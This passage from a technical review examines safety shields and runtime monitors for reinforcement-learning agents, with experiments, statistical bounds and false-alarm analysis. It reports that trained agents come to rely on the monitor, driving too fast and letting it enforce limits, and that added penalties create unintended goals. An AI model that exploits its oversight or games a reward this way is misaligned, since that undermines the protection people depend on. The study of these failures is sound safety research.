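They generated 30 random grids at each of five sizes and trained ten agents with the monitors and ten without on every grid, a total of 3,000 training runs. A run converged if the agent reliably reached the goal, the length of its route stabilised, its average reward was positive and its value estimates were accurate. The monitored agents had no catastrophes. The other results were:

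| Grid size | Converged with monitors | Converged without | Average deaths per converged run without monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

On grids where both monitored and unmonitored agents converged, the monitored agents needed about 39 to 55% fewer steps on average. Some unmonitored agents kept dying long after they had converged.

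The death counts come only from runs that converged. On the largest grids, only six of 300 runs (2%) did, so the average is weak evidence about a typical unmonitored agent. The runs that failed to converge may have had far more deaths.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the faster learning came from preventing deaths. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated to the agent's task, but two of them made the agent switch on the light and open the door, both of which were necessary to reach the goal. A version with only the water rule would have isolated the effect of preventing deaths.

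The safety result has three limits. People wrote the rules by hand, the software always recognised water correctly, and the monitors ran only while the agents were learning. Mallozzi and colleagues intended the monitors to stay on afterwards but left testing this for later.

Other evidence on learning speed is mixed. Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded agents found the best policy for the water tank much sooner than unshielded ones, but in *Seaquest* the shield made no difference to performance. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate several earlier studies of safe learning and found that in some, the proposed method had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

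### Whether agents come to depend on the monitor

Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested trained agents both with the monitor on and with it off. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that fell as the craft approached its target. They compared four kinds of monitor and two learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, which favours varied actions. They trained ten agents for each of 88 combinations and tested every agent 100 times.

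In the experiments, agents sometimes became dependent on the monitor, and whether this happened was partly due to chance. The results below are for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation on a two-dimensional docking task. One monitor used a stored description of the safe states, and the other simulated the fallback controller.

| Monitor | Punished for interventions? | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per test, monitor off |
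|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored safe states | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Stored safe states | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |

Hamilton and colleagues tested for dependence by checking whether success and return fell when they switched the monitor off. The agents in the first row pass, since they docked almost as often without the monitor, but they committed an average of 155 violations in tests that lasted 230 steps. They had learned to fly too fast and slow down at the end, while the monitor enforced the speed limit for them. For a safety invariant, the relevant measure is therefore the number of violations, shown in the last column.

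Punishment made dependence on the monitor less likely overall but didn't reliably prevent it. With the simulated fallback, punished agents committed as many violations as unpunished ones. Agents trained with the same algorithm balanced the pendulum in every test, with or without the monitor, whether or not they had been punished.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording only the replacement action, as if the agent had chosen it. With proximal policy optimisation, this failed almost completely in the docking tasks, which they attribute to a lack of exploration near the boundary. The algorithm is also designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, and the replacements were not. Soft actor-critic can learn from actions it did not choose, and it learned to balance the pendulum this way.

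Across all the experiments, the best training method used no monitor and punished actual violations. If violations during training were unacceptable, the best option was a monitor with punishment. However, Hamilton and colleagues judged the agents by their performance with the monitor off, while a system with a strict invariant would keep it on, which can change the ranking. With a monitor that made small corrections, unpunished agents docked in 96% of tests when it was on and 23% when it was off.

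An agent's dependence on the monitor therefore matters mainly if the monitor might fail. An agent that avoids most violations by itself would then provide some protection, but it would not guarantee the invariant. Even the punished agents in the second row averaged about one violation per test without the monitor.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. The agents that were punished for violations but trained without a monitor had the same training in each set of experiments, yet when tested without a monitor, they docked 68% of the time in one set and 93% in another.

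### Violations that a shield permits

Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded agents in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds on which WiseML's tests were based. In one environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways on each tile. It gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for falling into the lava.

The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, so its reward didn't mean it was safe. The shielded agents learned to earn a high reward early on and fell only a few times.

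Those falls still happened because Pranger and Könighofer configured the shields to permit some risk. Each shield computes an action's risk as the probability of eventually reaching the lava if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It permits every action whose risk is at most a threshold, which was 0.01 for one shield and 0.001 for the other.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over a run. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1% risk of a fall, the chance of at least one fall is 63%.

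The agent can also reach a state where every action exceeds the threshold. The shield then permits the least risky actions, since it has to permit something. Both rules are reasonable for a chance constraint, but they don't enforce an invariant.

In the second environment, the agent had to avoid being caught by an opponent that patrolled the grid. The threshold was zero, and the shield assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible moves for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded one kept getting caught. A zero threshold on the slippery tiles would forbid every action that could lead to an unavoidable risk of falling, however small, and might leave no route to the goal.

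### Unintended goals and missing experience

Punishing blocked actions adds a second goal to the task, and the agent may pursue it in ways the designer did not intend. Mallozzi and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for going in the right direction could learn to go in circles. Their own framework has the same risk, because it lets designers reward an agent for obeying a rule. Suppose an agent earned 0.1 points for every step it spent beside water without entering it, and lost 0.005 points per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing there forever would be worth 9.5 points, while reaching a 10-point goal 20 steps away would be worth only about 8.1, so the agent would never leave the water's edge.

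Punishing an agent for triggering the monitor can make it too cautious. Suppose a car earns 0.02 more points per step by driving close to the safe limit, but its random exploration triggers the monitor on 5% of those steps, and it loses 1 point each time. The average loss of 0.05 points per step is larger than the gain, so the car learns to stay further away, even though a policy without random actions could drive there safely. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only the agent that received no punishments and submitted a ranked list of three actions found the best path. The others settled on a worse one.

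A related objection is that a monitored agent never experiences states outside the boundary. The agent doesn't need that experience while the monitor works, but if the monitor fails, the agent enters states that were missing from its training, where its behaviour is hard to predict.

The monitor can also limit the agent's experience inside the boundary. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that Simplex helped learning most in their study because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent collect more varied experience.

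One possible remedy is to simulate the blocked action and add the predicted result to the training data, so the agent can learn about the crash without having one. Hamilton and colleagues describe this method but leave testing it to future work. The simulation requires a model that remains accurate outside the safe set, whereas the monitor only has to predict that an action would leave it.

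## When the environment model is unknown or out of date

A shield's guarantee depends on a model that allows everything the real environment can do. Engineers use reinforcement learning because they do not fully know the environment, so requiring such a model seems to defeat the purpose. This is not a problem for the hot-water tank, because the agent learns about the heater's energy use and the monitor only needs to know how fast the water can flow. The problem becomes serious when the unknown facts affect safety, or when a known fact changes.

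Suppose someone replaces the pump that feeds the tank, and the inflow rises from 2 to 2.5 litres a second. The monitor still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, the limit calculated for the old pump. The valve then has to stay open for three seconds and lets in 7.5 litres. If nobody uses hot water, the level reaches 100.5 litres and the tank overflows.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

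A monitor can compare each observation with what the model allows, as the *Predictive Varanus* tool does. The tank's model allows a rise of at most 2 litres a second, so a rise of 2.5 litres in one second proves the model wrong.

But demand can hide the change. While people draw at least half a litre a second, the level rises by no more than 2 litres a second, and every reading fits the old model. The readings show the change only when demand drops below half a litre a second, which is also when the tank can overflow.

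Evidence that the model is wrong may also appear after the harmful decision. Suppose the sensor rounds down to whole litres and the valve opens at exactly 93. The next readings are 95, 98 and 100. The rise to 95 fits the model, but the rise to 98 does not. By then the tank is less than a second from overflowing, and the controller can shut the valve only by breaking the three-second rule. A fallback controller has the same problem, because engineers used the same model to work out where the fallback is safe.

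Engineers can gain time by using a wider assumption for the shield than for the alarm. The shield could allow for an inflow of 3 litres a second, while the alarm sounds at any rise above 2. The agent could then open the valve only up to 90 litres. With the new pump, the level would reach at most 97.5 litres, and engineers could correct the model before anything overflowed. This approach reduces the agent's working range by 3 litres, and it would still fail if the inflow jumped to 4 litres a second.

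Errors in a probabilistic model are harder to detect, because one unlikely event does not contradict it. Suppose a robot's model gives a 10% chance of slipping at each step, but worn tyres have raised the real chance to 20%. A standard sequential test given both values needs about 100 steps on average to tell them apart with a 1% chance of error. For a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 12,000 steps. The event happens about 23 times during those steps, so the test is far too slow if the event is a collision.

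### The cost of learning the probabilities

Engineers without a model can estimate one from data. Suppose they take an action $n$ times in the same state and record how often a certain outcome follows. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency $\hat p$ is far from the true probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, this requires

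$$n = \frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 26{,}500$$

At ten samples a second, that takes 44 minutes for one probability, not counting the time needed to return to the same state before each trial. A model with 500 unknown probabilities needs more data for each, because all the estimates have to be right at once. For 99% confidence in the whole model, each probability needs about 57,600 samples, for a total of 28.8 million.

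Most of this data is needed to make the estimate precise. An estimate ten times as precise needs a hundred times as much data, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% takes only 2.7 times as much.

Collecting the samples can also cause the violations that the model is supposed to prevent. If a valve setting bursts a pipe 5% of the time, 26,500 trials would burst about 1,300 pipes. Engineers would stop much sooner, because a rough estimate is enough to reject the setting, but they would still have to burst some pipes to get that estimate unless they had a simulator that already reproduced the danger.

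Hoeffding's inequality gives wider intervals than necessary for rare events because its bound has to hold for every possible value of $p$. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates the interval from the exact probabilities of the possible counts. If an outcome never occurs in about 530 trials, the upper limit on its probability is below 1% at 99% confidence. The limit never reaches zero, and even after a million trials without the outcome it is about 0.0005%.

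### Planning for the worst probabilities

A shield that treats estimates as exact will permit a dangerous action whenever it underestimates the action's risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead sample each action in a simulator and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition probability that matters for safety. They then assume the worst-case probabilities within those intervals.

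For each state $s$, the method computes an upper limit $\beta(s)$ on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible. This limit is 1 in unsafe states. Elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every set of probabilities that fits the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$.

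The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. It may choose an action only if the worst-case average of the budgets it needs afterwards is no larger than its current budget. Suppose the budget is 5% and the robot slips on a shortcut with a probability between 5% and 15%. After a slip, even the safest behaviour may lead to a violation 20% of the time, but without a slip the robot can stay safe. The worst-case risk is 0.15 × 20% = 3%, so the shield permits the shortcut. With less data, the interval might extend to 40%, which would raise the worst-case risk to 8%. The robot could then not always take the shortcut, though it could still choose it at random some of the time.

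The budget also limits the risk over the whole run. In the example, the robot has a budget of 20% after a slip and about 2.4% otherwise, so the worst-case average remains 5%. A shield that permits 1% risk at every decision does not limit the total, which is why risk accumulated on Pranger and Könighofer's slippery tiles.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. They also prove that, under some further conditions on the model, the shield reduces reward very little once the intervals are narrow.

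The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and a Pac-Man game in which a ghost chases the player. The intervals had an overall confidence of 95%, and the number of samples for each action in each state ranged from 10 to 20,000. Agents with robust shields stayed within the permitted probability of violation. Agents whose shields treated the estimates as exact often exceeded it at small and moderate sample sizes, although they also often earned high rewards.

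With few samples, the robust shields were so cautious that they reduced rewards. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals were initially so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Rewards rose with more data and approached those of an agent whose shield used the exact probabilities. Sampling just one action 20,000 times in each of the Pac-Man model's 4,624 states takes more than 92 million samples, which is practical only in a simulator.

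The limits were also generous, allowing the agent to violate the rule in half of its runs in four of the six environments. The strictest limit was 1%, but each measurement of safety used only 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. A policy with a 5% violation rate would get through 45 episodes without a violation about 10% of the time, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests that the agent meets the 1% limit.

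### Rebuilding the shield during learning

Without a simulator, the agent has to collect the data itself, in the environment where violations matter. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine learning the policy, estimating the model and building the shield in one loop:

1. The agent runs for 1,000 episodes under the current shield, and the program counts every transition.
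2. The program calculates a new interval for each transition probability.
3. A model checker computes a new shield from the worst probabilities in those intervals, and the loop starts again.

The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The shield constantly falls back on this rule at the start, because without data every action looks dangerous.

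A shield like this can block its own improvement because it treats untried actions the same way as actions that have often caused harm, and the agent cannot collect evidence about actions it never takes. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking at random from all actions, which makes an average of five unprotected choices in a 100-step episode. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agents in two of the five environments missed better routes.

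They repeated each experiment 100 times. The results for the final policies were:

| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from another plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Walk around a predator to a goal | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals without falling into holes | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe and a more rewarding road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
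| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 4.0% |

In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield caused about as many violations during training as agents with a shield built from the exact probabilities. Agents without a shield generally caused more, especially in the crossroads and gravity environments.

The aircraft result shows a weakness of worst-case planning. Suppose a familiar route has a risk interval of 7% to 9%, while a rarely used one has an interval of 0 to 60% but a real risk of 1%. The shield compares 9% with 60% and keeps the agent on the familiar route. Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect with the other plane. Optimistic shields, which assume the best probabilities in each interval, let the agent explore more, so cautious shields did not always produce the safer policy.

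How far ahead the shield looked also mattered. At the crossroads, agents whose shield looked at most 75 steps ahead took the more rewarding road. They earned 9.57 instead of 5.12, but 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. The share of unsafe aircraft episodes rose to 12.9% when the shield was replaced every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000.

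This method relies on the strong assumptions that engineers know which transitions are possible, even if they do not know the probabilities, and that the environment does not change. The default way of calculating intervals has no guarantee for finite data. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality does, but its estimates were sometimes not precise enough.

A change in the environment can make the default intervals narrow and wrong. Suppose a robot slips in 100 of its first 1,000 trials. With the settings used in the experiments and a starting interval of 0 to 100%, the calculated interval is 9.9% to 10.9%. The true probability of slipping then rises to 20%, and the robot slips in 20 of the next 100 trials. The new interval is 10.8% to 11.7%, still far below 20%. The method gives new data slightly more weight when they conflict with the old interval, but after 1,000 trials the extra weight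 is negligible.

Discarding old data solves this problem but widens the intervals again, so the agent has to repeat much of its exploration. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that updates an incorrect model during operation and periodically builds new shields from it. Until each new shield is ready, the system relies on the old one.

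Adapting is much easier when engineers know the equations and only a parameter has changed. For the tank, they know that the level rises by the inflow minus the demand, so a flow meter on the inlet could measure the new inflow within seconds.

### Replacing the model with a learned estimate of risk

Some methods learn the risk of each action directly, without learning a model of the environment. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, train a neural network called a critic to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. Their shield, ProSh, uses these estimates where other shields would use a model.

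ProSh gives the agent a budget of expected cost. If the agent's choices would exceed it, the shield mixes them with the action that the critic rates safest. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent's choices have an expected cost of 9, and the safest action has an expected cost of 1. Leaving out discounting, the shield uses the safest action with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{9 - 5}{9 - 1} = 0.5$$

and the average cost becomes 5.

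The proof bounds the expected discounted cost by

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. The budgets in the experiments were only 5 and 10. A new critic also makes its largest errors early in training, when the agent most needs protection, and nobody can measure $\Delta$ without knowing the true costs.

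Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli tested ProSh on six simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. In the two tasks with a speed limit, a running half-cheetah and a hopping robot, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In the two tasks where a robot had to circle inside a boundary, the average cost stayed within the limit only after a short initial period. In the last two tasks, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost came close to the limit or below it, but the variation between runs extended above it.

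ProSh got more reward on the half-cheetah than the three on-policy methods, including constrained policy optimisation, which exceeded the cost limit. In the goal tasks, it got less reward than constrained policy optimisation but kept costs lower. Another method, PPO-Saute, was safe in all six tasks and got the most reward on the hopper, but almost none in the goal tasks.

Even a perfect critic would not make ProSh enforce an invariant, because its budget is an expected-cost constraint.

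### Learned models when the state is hidden

The methods above assume that the system's current state is known. But an aircraft that uses cameras to check a runway has only noisy observations of the vehicles on the ground. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such cases that estimates the probability of a violation within a set number of steps and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

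The monitor relies on a hidden Markov model, which describes how the real state changes and how likely each sensor reading is in each state. Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each transition probability from simulated runs, using much the same updating method as Brorholt and colleagues. Given the observations so far, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals.

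Suppose a vehicle waits beside the runway, and a monitor should raise an alarm if the chance that the vehicle will drive into the aircraft's path exceeds 25%. Limited data give an estimate of 20%, with an interval from 10% to 30%. A monitor that uses only the estimate does not raise the alarm, while one that uses the top of the interval does. If the true chance is 28%, the first monitor has missed a necessary alarm.

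To save data, the learning program looks for observation sequences where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart. It then samples more runs from the states that could have produced those sequences, until the average gap is small enough. In one test, this achieved the same accuracy while exploring about two thirds as many states.

The benchmarks included runway landings, two robots that had to avoid each other, and the game of snakes and ladders. They did not include a reinforcement learning agent, so the results measure errors in the warnings instead of reward. In a typical robot test, a monitor that used single probability estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. The interval monitor almost never did, and its false alarm rate stayed close to that of an ideal monitor with the exact probabilities. The interval monitor also did better than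 predictors trained without an environment model.

Using intervals made the monitor more cautious but slower. In one robot benchmark, a risk estimate took 20 milliseconds with intervals and 1.8 milliseconds without. On the largest airport models, every learned monitor was far from the ideal, and Skurka and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from those tests.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one. The learning method guarantees this only in the limit of infinite data, and only if engineers have identified the right states. Even the ideal monitor can miss a violation, because the same camera images can come from a safe or a dangerous situation.

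### High confidence is not certainty

The robust shield for Pac-Man guarantees with 95% confidence that the ghost catches the player in at most 5% of episodes. The samples have up to a 5% chance of being misleading, in which case the guarantee sets no limit on how often the player is caught. Before sampling begins, the probability that the player is caught in an episode is therefore at most $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or almost 10%.

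More data can shrink both numbers, but it cannot make the result an invariant, because no number of trials can prove that an outcome is impossible. Somebody has to specify which outcomes are impossible.

To handle this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that engineers know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 530 identical outcomes are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that no other outcome is possible. But if a valve setting bursts the pipe once in 10,000 uses, the 1% minimum is wrong, and 530 trials would still pass without a burst about 95% of the time.

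If engineers know which transitions are possible, they can compute the recoverable set without learning the probabilities, so they need no samples. Learning the probabilities lets the agent take actions with a small risk of violating the invariant, which can help a lot when the strict invariant forbids nearly every action, as it would for the rover exploring Mars. But permitting those actions replaces the invariant with a chance constraint.

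### Modelling only what affects safety

An incomplete model of the environment may still be enough, because the monitor needs to model only a small part of it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues leave rewards out of their safety model. In their example, a service robot shares narrow factory corridors with transport robots, and the shield's model includes only where the robots are and where they might go next.

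Leaving details out of the shield's model can save a lot of work. The Pac-Man board has 28 free cells that may hold coins, so there are up to 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for each position of the player and ghost. The shield ignores the coins and needs only 4,624 states. In one of the streaming tasks, leaving out the data buffer reduces 44,440 possible observations to 2,222 states, so learning the probabilities takes about a twentieth of the samples.

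The reply works well when the agent has to learn about rewards and engineers already understand the dangers, but less well when the dangerous part of the environment is unknown. The factory shield needs a model of how the transport robots choose their routes, and Könighofer and colleagues assume that somebody provides one. A shield for a car would similarly need a model of pedestrians.

Deciding which variables to leave out of a model also requires knowledge of the environment. Skurka and colleagues tested this by hiding some of the system's variables from the learning program. In snakes and ladders, the interval monitor then underestimated the risk of some sequences, and its convergence guarantee no longer applied. Similarly, if a braking model leaves out tyre wear, more driving data will give a more precise average over new and worn tyres, but that average will still be too optimistic for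 worn tyres.

The tank's safety model contains only a few numbers, yet the new pump changed one of them. A reliable limit on that number protects the tank. Engineers could fit a valve that restricts the inflow to 2.5 litres a second and lower the opening limit from 93 to 92 litres. They would not need to collect any data, and the agent's operating range would shrink by one litre.

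## Monitors that learn to predict violations from past runs

Engineers can protect the hot-water tank with a small model because they know what makes it overflow. For a car in dense traffic, they may not be able to write even a small model, because a collision depends on how several drivers react to one another. But they may have thousands of recorded runs and know which ended in a collision. A program can learn from these records which patterns tend to come before a violation, then check new runs for them.

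A learned monitor makes two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, warning of a violation that would not have happened, or miss a violation, giving no warning before it happens.

### An alarm based on the agent's own ratings

SMARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, predicts violations from an agent's Q-values, its ratings of the actions available in each state. It does not need the agent's weights or training data. The ratings summarise what the agent expects to happen next, so they may change when a run is going wrong. Building the monitor takes four steps:

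1. Run the trained agent many times and label each run safe or unsafe. For an agent that drives on a simulated highway, this gave 4,000 runs, of which 222 ended in a collision.
2. Group similar states. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong together if $\lceil Q(s_1,a)/d \rceil = \lceil Q(s_2,a)/d \rceil$ for every action $a$, which means that their ratings fall in the same intervals of width $d$. With $d = 0.2$, ratings of 0.85 and 0.93 match, but 0.79 falls in the next interval down. This reduced 115,730 highway states to 136 groups.
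3. Describe each run by a list of yes-or-no entries that record which groups it visited. The list leaves out the order of the visits.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the runs. The average of their outputs is the estimated probability of a violation.

During a new run, the monitor updates the list after every step and computes a new estimate. It also computes a 95% confidence interval from the disagreement between the trees:

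$$\bar{X} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $m$ the number of trees. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. If 100 trees give an average of 45% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the upper end is 50.9% and the alarm sounds.

The interval shows how precisely the monitor has estimated the forest's average prediction, not how accurate that average is. With 400 trees and the same disagreement among them, the upper end would be 47.9% and the alarm would not go off, even though there was no new information about the run. It is therefore safer to use the interval to adjust the alarm than to read it as a statement about the chance of a crash.

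Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs of each of three simulated tasks. A violation meant that the cart balancing a pole moved too far from the centre (Cart-Pole), a car in a valley crossed the left-hand border (Mountain-Car), or a car on a highway hit another vehicle.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Steps left at the alarm, average | Steps left, worst case |
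|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

The highway results are much weaker. The monitor missed 19 collisions, and its false alarms outnumbered its correct ones. In the worst case, the alarm came one step before the collision. If the car's last chance to brake was two steps before the collision, that alarm counts as a correct prediction but comes too late to prevent it.

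Fewer false alarms generally mean later warnings. When the researchers waited to raise an alarm until the *lower* end of the interval reached 50%, the false alarms in Cart-Pole disappeared, but the shortest warning fell from 67 steps to 8.

The monitor also cannot distinguish between states in which the agent rates its actions identically. If the agent gives its actions the same ratings on black ice as on a dry road, both states fall in the same group, and the forest has no way to separate them.

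Further training of the agent can also move states into groups that are absent from the forest's training data, and in the experiments the monitor ignored such groups. For example, an update that raised every rating by 0.2 would move every state into a different group without changing the highway agent's choices. The tests covered only agents that had finished training.

### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

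Between 6% and 13% of the runs in these tests were unsafe. A system that is ready for use should have far fewer. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is unsafe, and that a monitor detects 99% of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. In a million runs there are then

- 100 unsafe runs, which produce 99 correct alarms, and
- 999,900 safe runs, which produce 9,999 false alarms.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about one in a hundred. In general, if a share $p$ of runs is unsafe, the monitor detects a share $d$ of them, and it raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of safe runs, then

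$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If one run in ten were unsafe, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, so a test set with many violations makes a monitor look much more reliable than it will be in use.

For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 safe test runs without a false alarm. The Cart-Pole test had 901 safe runs, so even its perfect result with the stricter alarm shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

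The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. Slowing down slightly in one run out of a hundred does little harm. But if the response is an emergency stop on a motorway, the car would make about 100 needless stops for each necessary one, and some of those could cause crashes.

If every correct alarm prevents a violation, a monitor that misses one unsafe run in a hundred lowers the violation rate from one in 10,000 runs to one in a million. That is a large improvement, but a strict invariant allows no violations.

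### Collision warnings for a driving system

A monitor's error rate can also be much higher per run than per moment. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and tested it in a traffic simulator. Twenty times a second, the monitor collects the obstacles Apollo has detected, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands. A small neural network uses the latest five sets of these outputs to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. Each estimate takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

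Cheng and colleagues chose one alarm threshold to flag 5% of safe moments and a stricter one to flag 1%. They also tried requiring three flagged moments in a row. The false alarms below follow from the precision they report:

| Alarm rule | Highway: collisions with an alarm | Highway: safe runs with an alarm | Intersection: collisions with an alarm | Intersection: safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
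| 5% of moments | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| 5%, three in a row | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| 1% of moments | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

A highway run contains about 430 moments, so a 5% rate leaves many chances for a false alarm. With the looser threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in every highway run that ended in a collision, but also in 84% of those that did not. Only 37% of the highway runs with an alarm ended in a collision, compared with a third of all highway runs.

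The warning times need the same caution. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before a collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection, but Cheng and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise only the last three seconds before a collision. At least half the highway warnings therefore began before the period labelled dangerous, and some may have been false alarms in runs that happened to end in a collision later. Cheng and colleagues make the same criticism of a rule-based monitor they used for comparison.

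However, the monitor flagged dangerous moments more often than safe ones. On the highway, it flagged 49% of dangerous moments and about 7% of safe ones. At the intersection, it flagged 65% and about 5%. A simple rule based on time to collision also raised an alarm before every intersection collision, but its median warning was only 1.1 seconds, and it detected no highway collisions.

To improve the monitor, the researchers ran six more hours of simulation on traffic situations similar to those it had misjudged. The share of dangerous moments it flagged rose to 56% on the highway and 75% at the intersection. The new version still missed about 69% of the dangerous moments that the original had missed on the highway, and about 52% of those at the intersection.

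### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing an alarm threshold with a known limit on one kind of error. Suppose engineers have a trained monitor and 99 new successful runs, and give each run a score equal to the highest risk estimate at any step. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, they sort the 99 scores and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. With $N$ calibration runs and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the rank of the threshold is

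$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

The proof is a counting argument. If the next successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

The score is the highest estimate in the run, so the limit covers the whole run and false alarms cannot build up as they did on the highway. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this choice simple but conservative, because one threshold has to allow for the riskiest moment of a normal run.

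The proof holds even if the score does not predict failure. A monitor that gave each run a random score would also raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but it would detect only 5% of failures.

Calibrating the threshold takes a minimum number of runs. For a 5% limit on false alarms, the minimum is 19, and the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With fewer runs, even the highest score is too low. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this minimum for each task. A limit of one false alarm in 10,000 runs would take 9,999 calibration runs.

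The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have collected. Their 19 runs may all have had unusually low scores, so there is a 14% chance that the real false alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 runs, this chance falls to 2.5%.

### Calibrating on successes or on failures

Calibrating the threshold on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed violations. If the monitor raises an alarm only for scores above 0.6 and most failed runs score around 0.5, it misses most failures even though its false alarm rate stays within the 5% limit.

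Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, calibrate a monitor this way for robots controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor reads the network's internal signals and learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. During training, the highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest score in a successful one, which lets the monitor learn which moments indicate failure.

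Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures the monitor detected and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm. With one robot policy in simulation, balanced accuracy was 85% on tasks from the monitor's training and 83% on new tasks. With another policy on a different benchmark, it was 86% on training tasks and 71% on new ones. On a real robot arm, it was between 91% and 97%.

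These results are averages over permitted false alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. If 20% of successful runs triggered an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 71% would mean that the monitor detected about 63% of the failures. It would miss the other 37%, and the calibration does not limit this miss rate.

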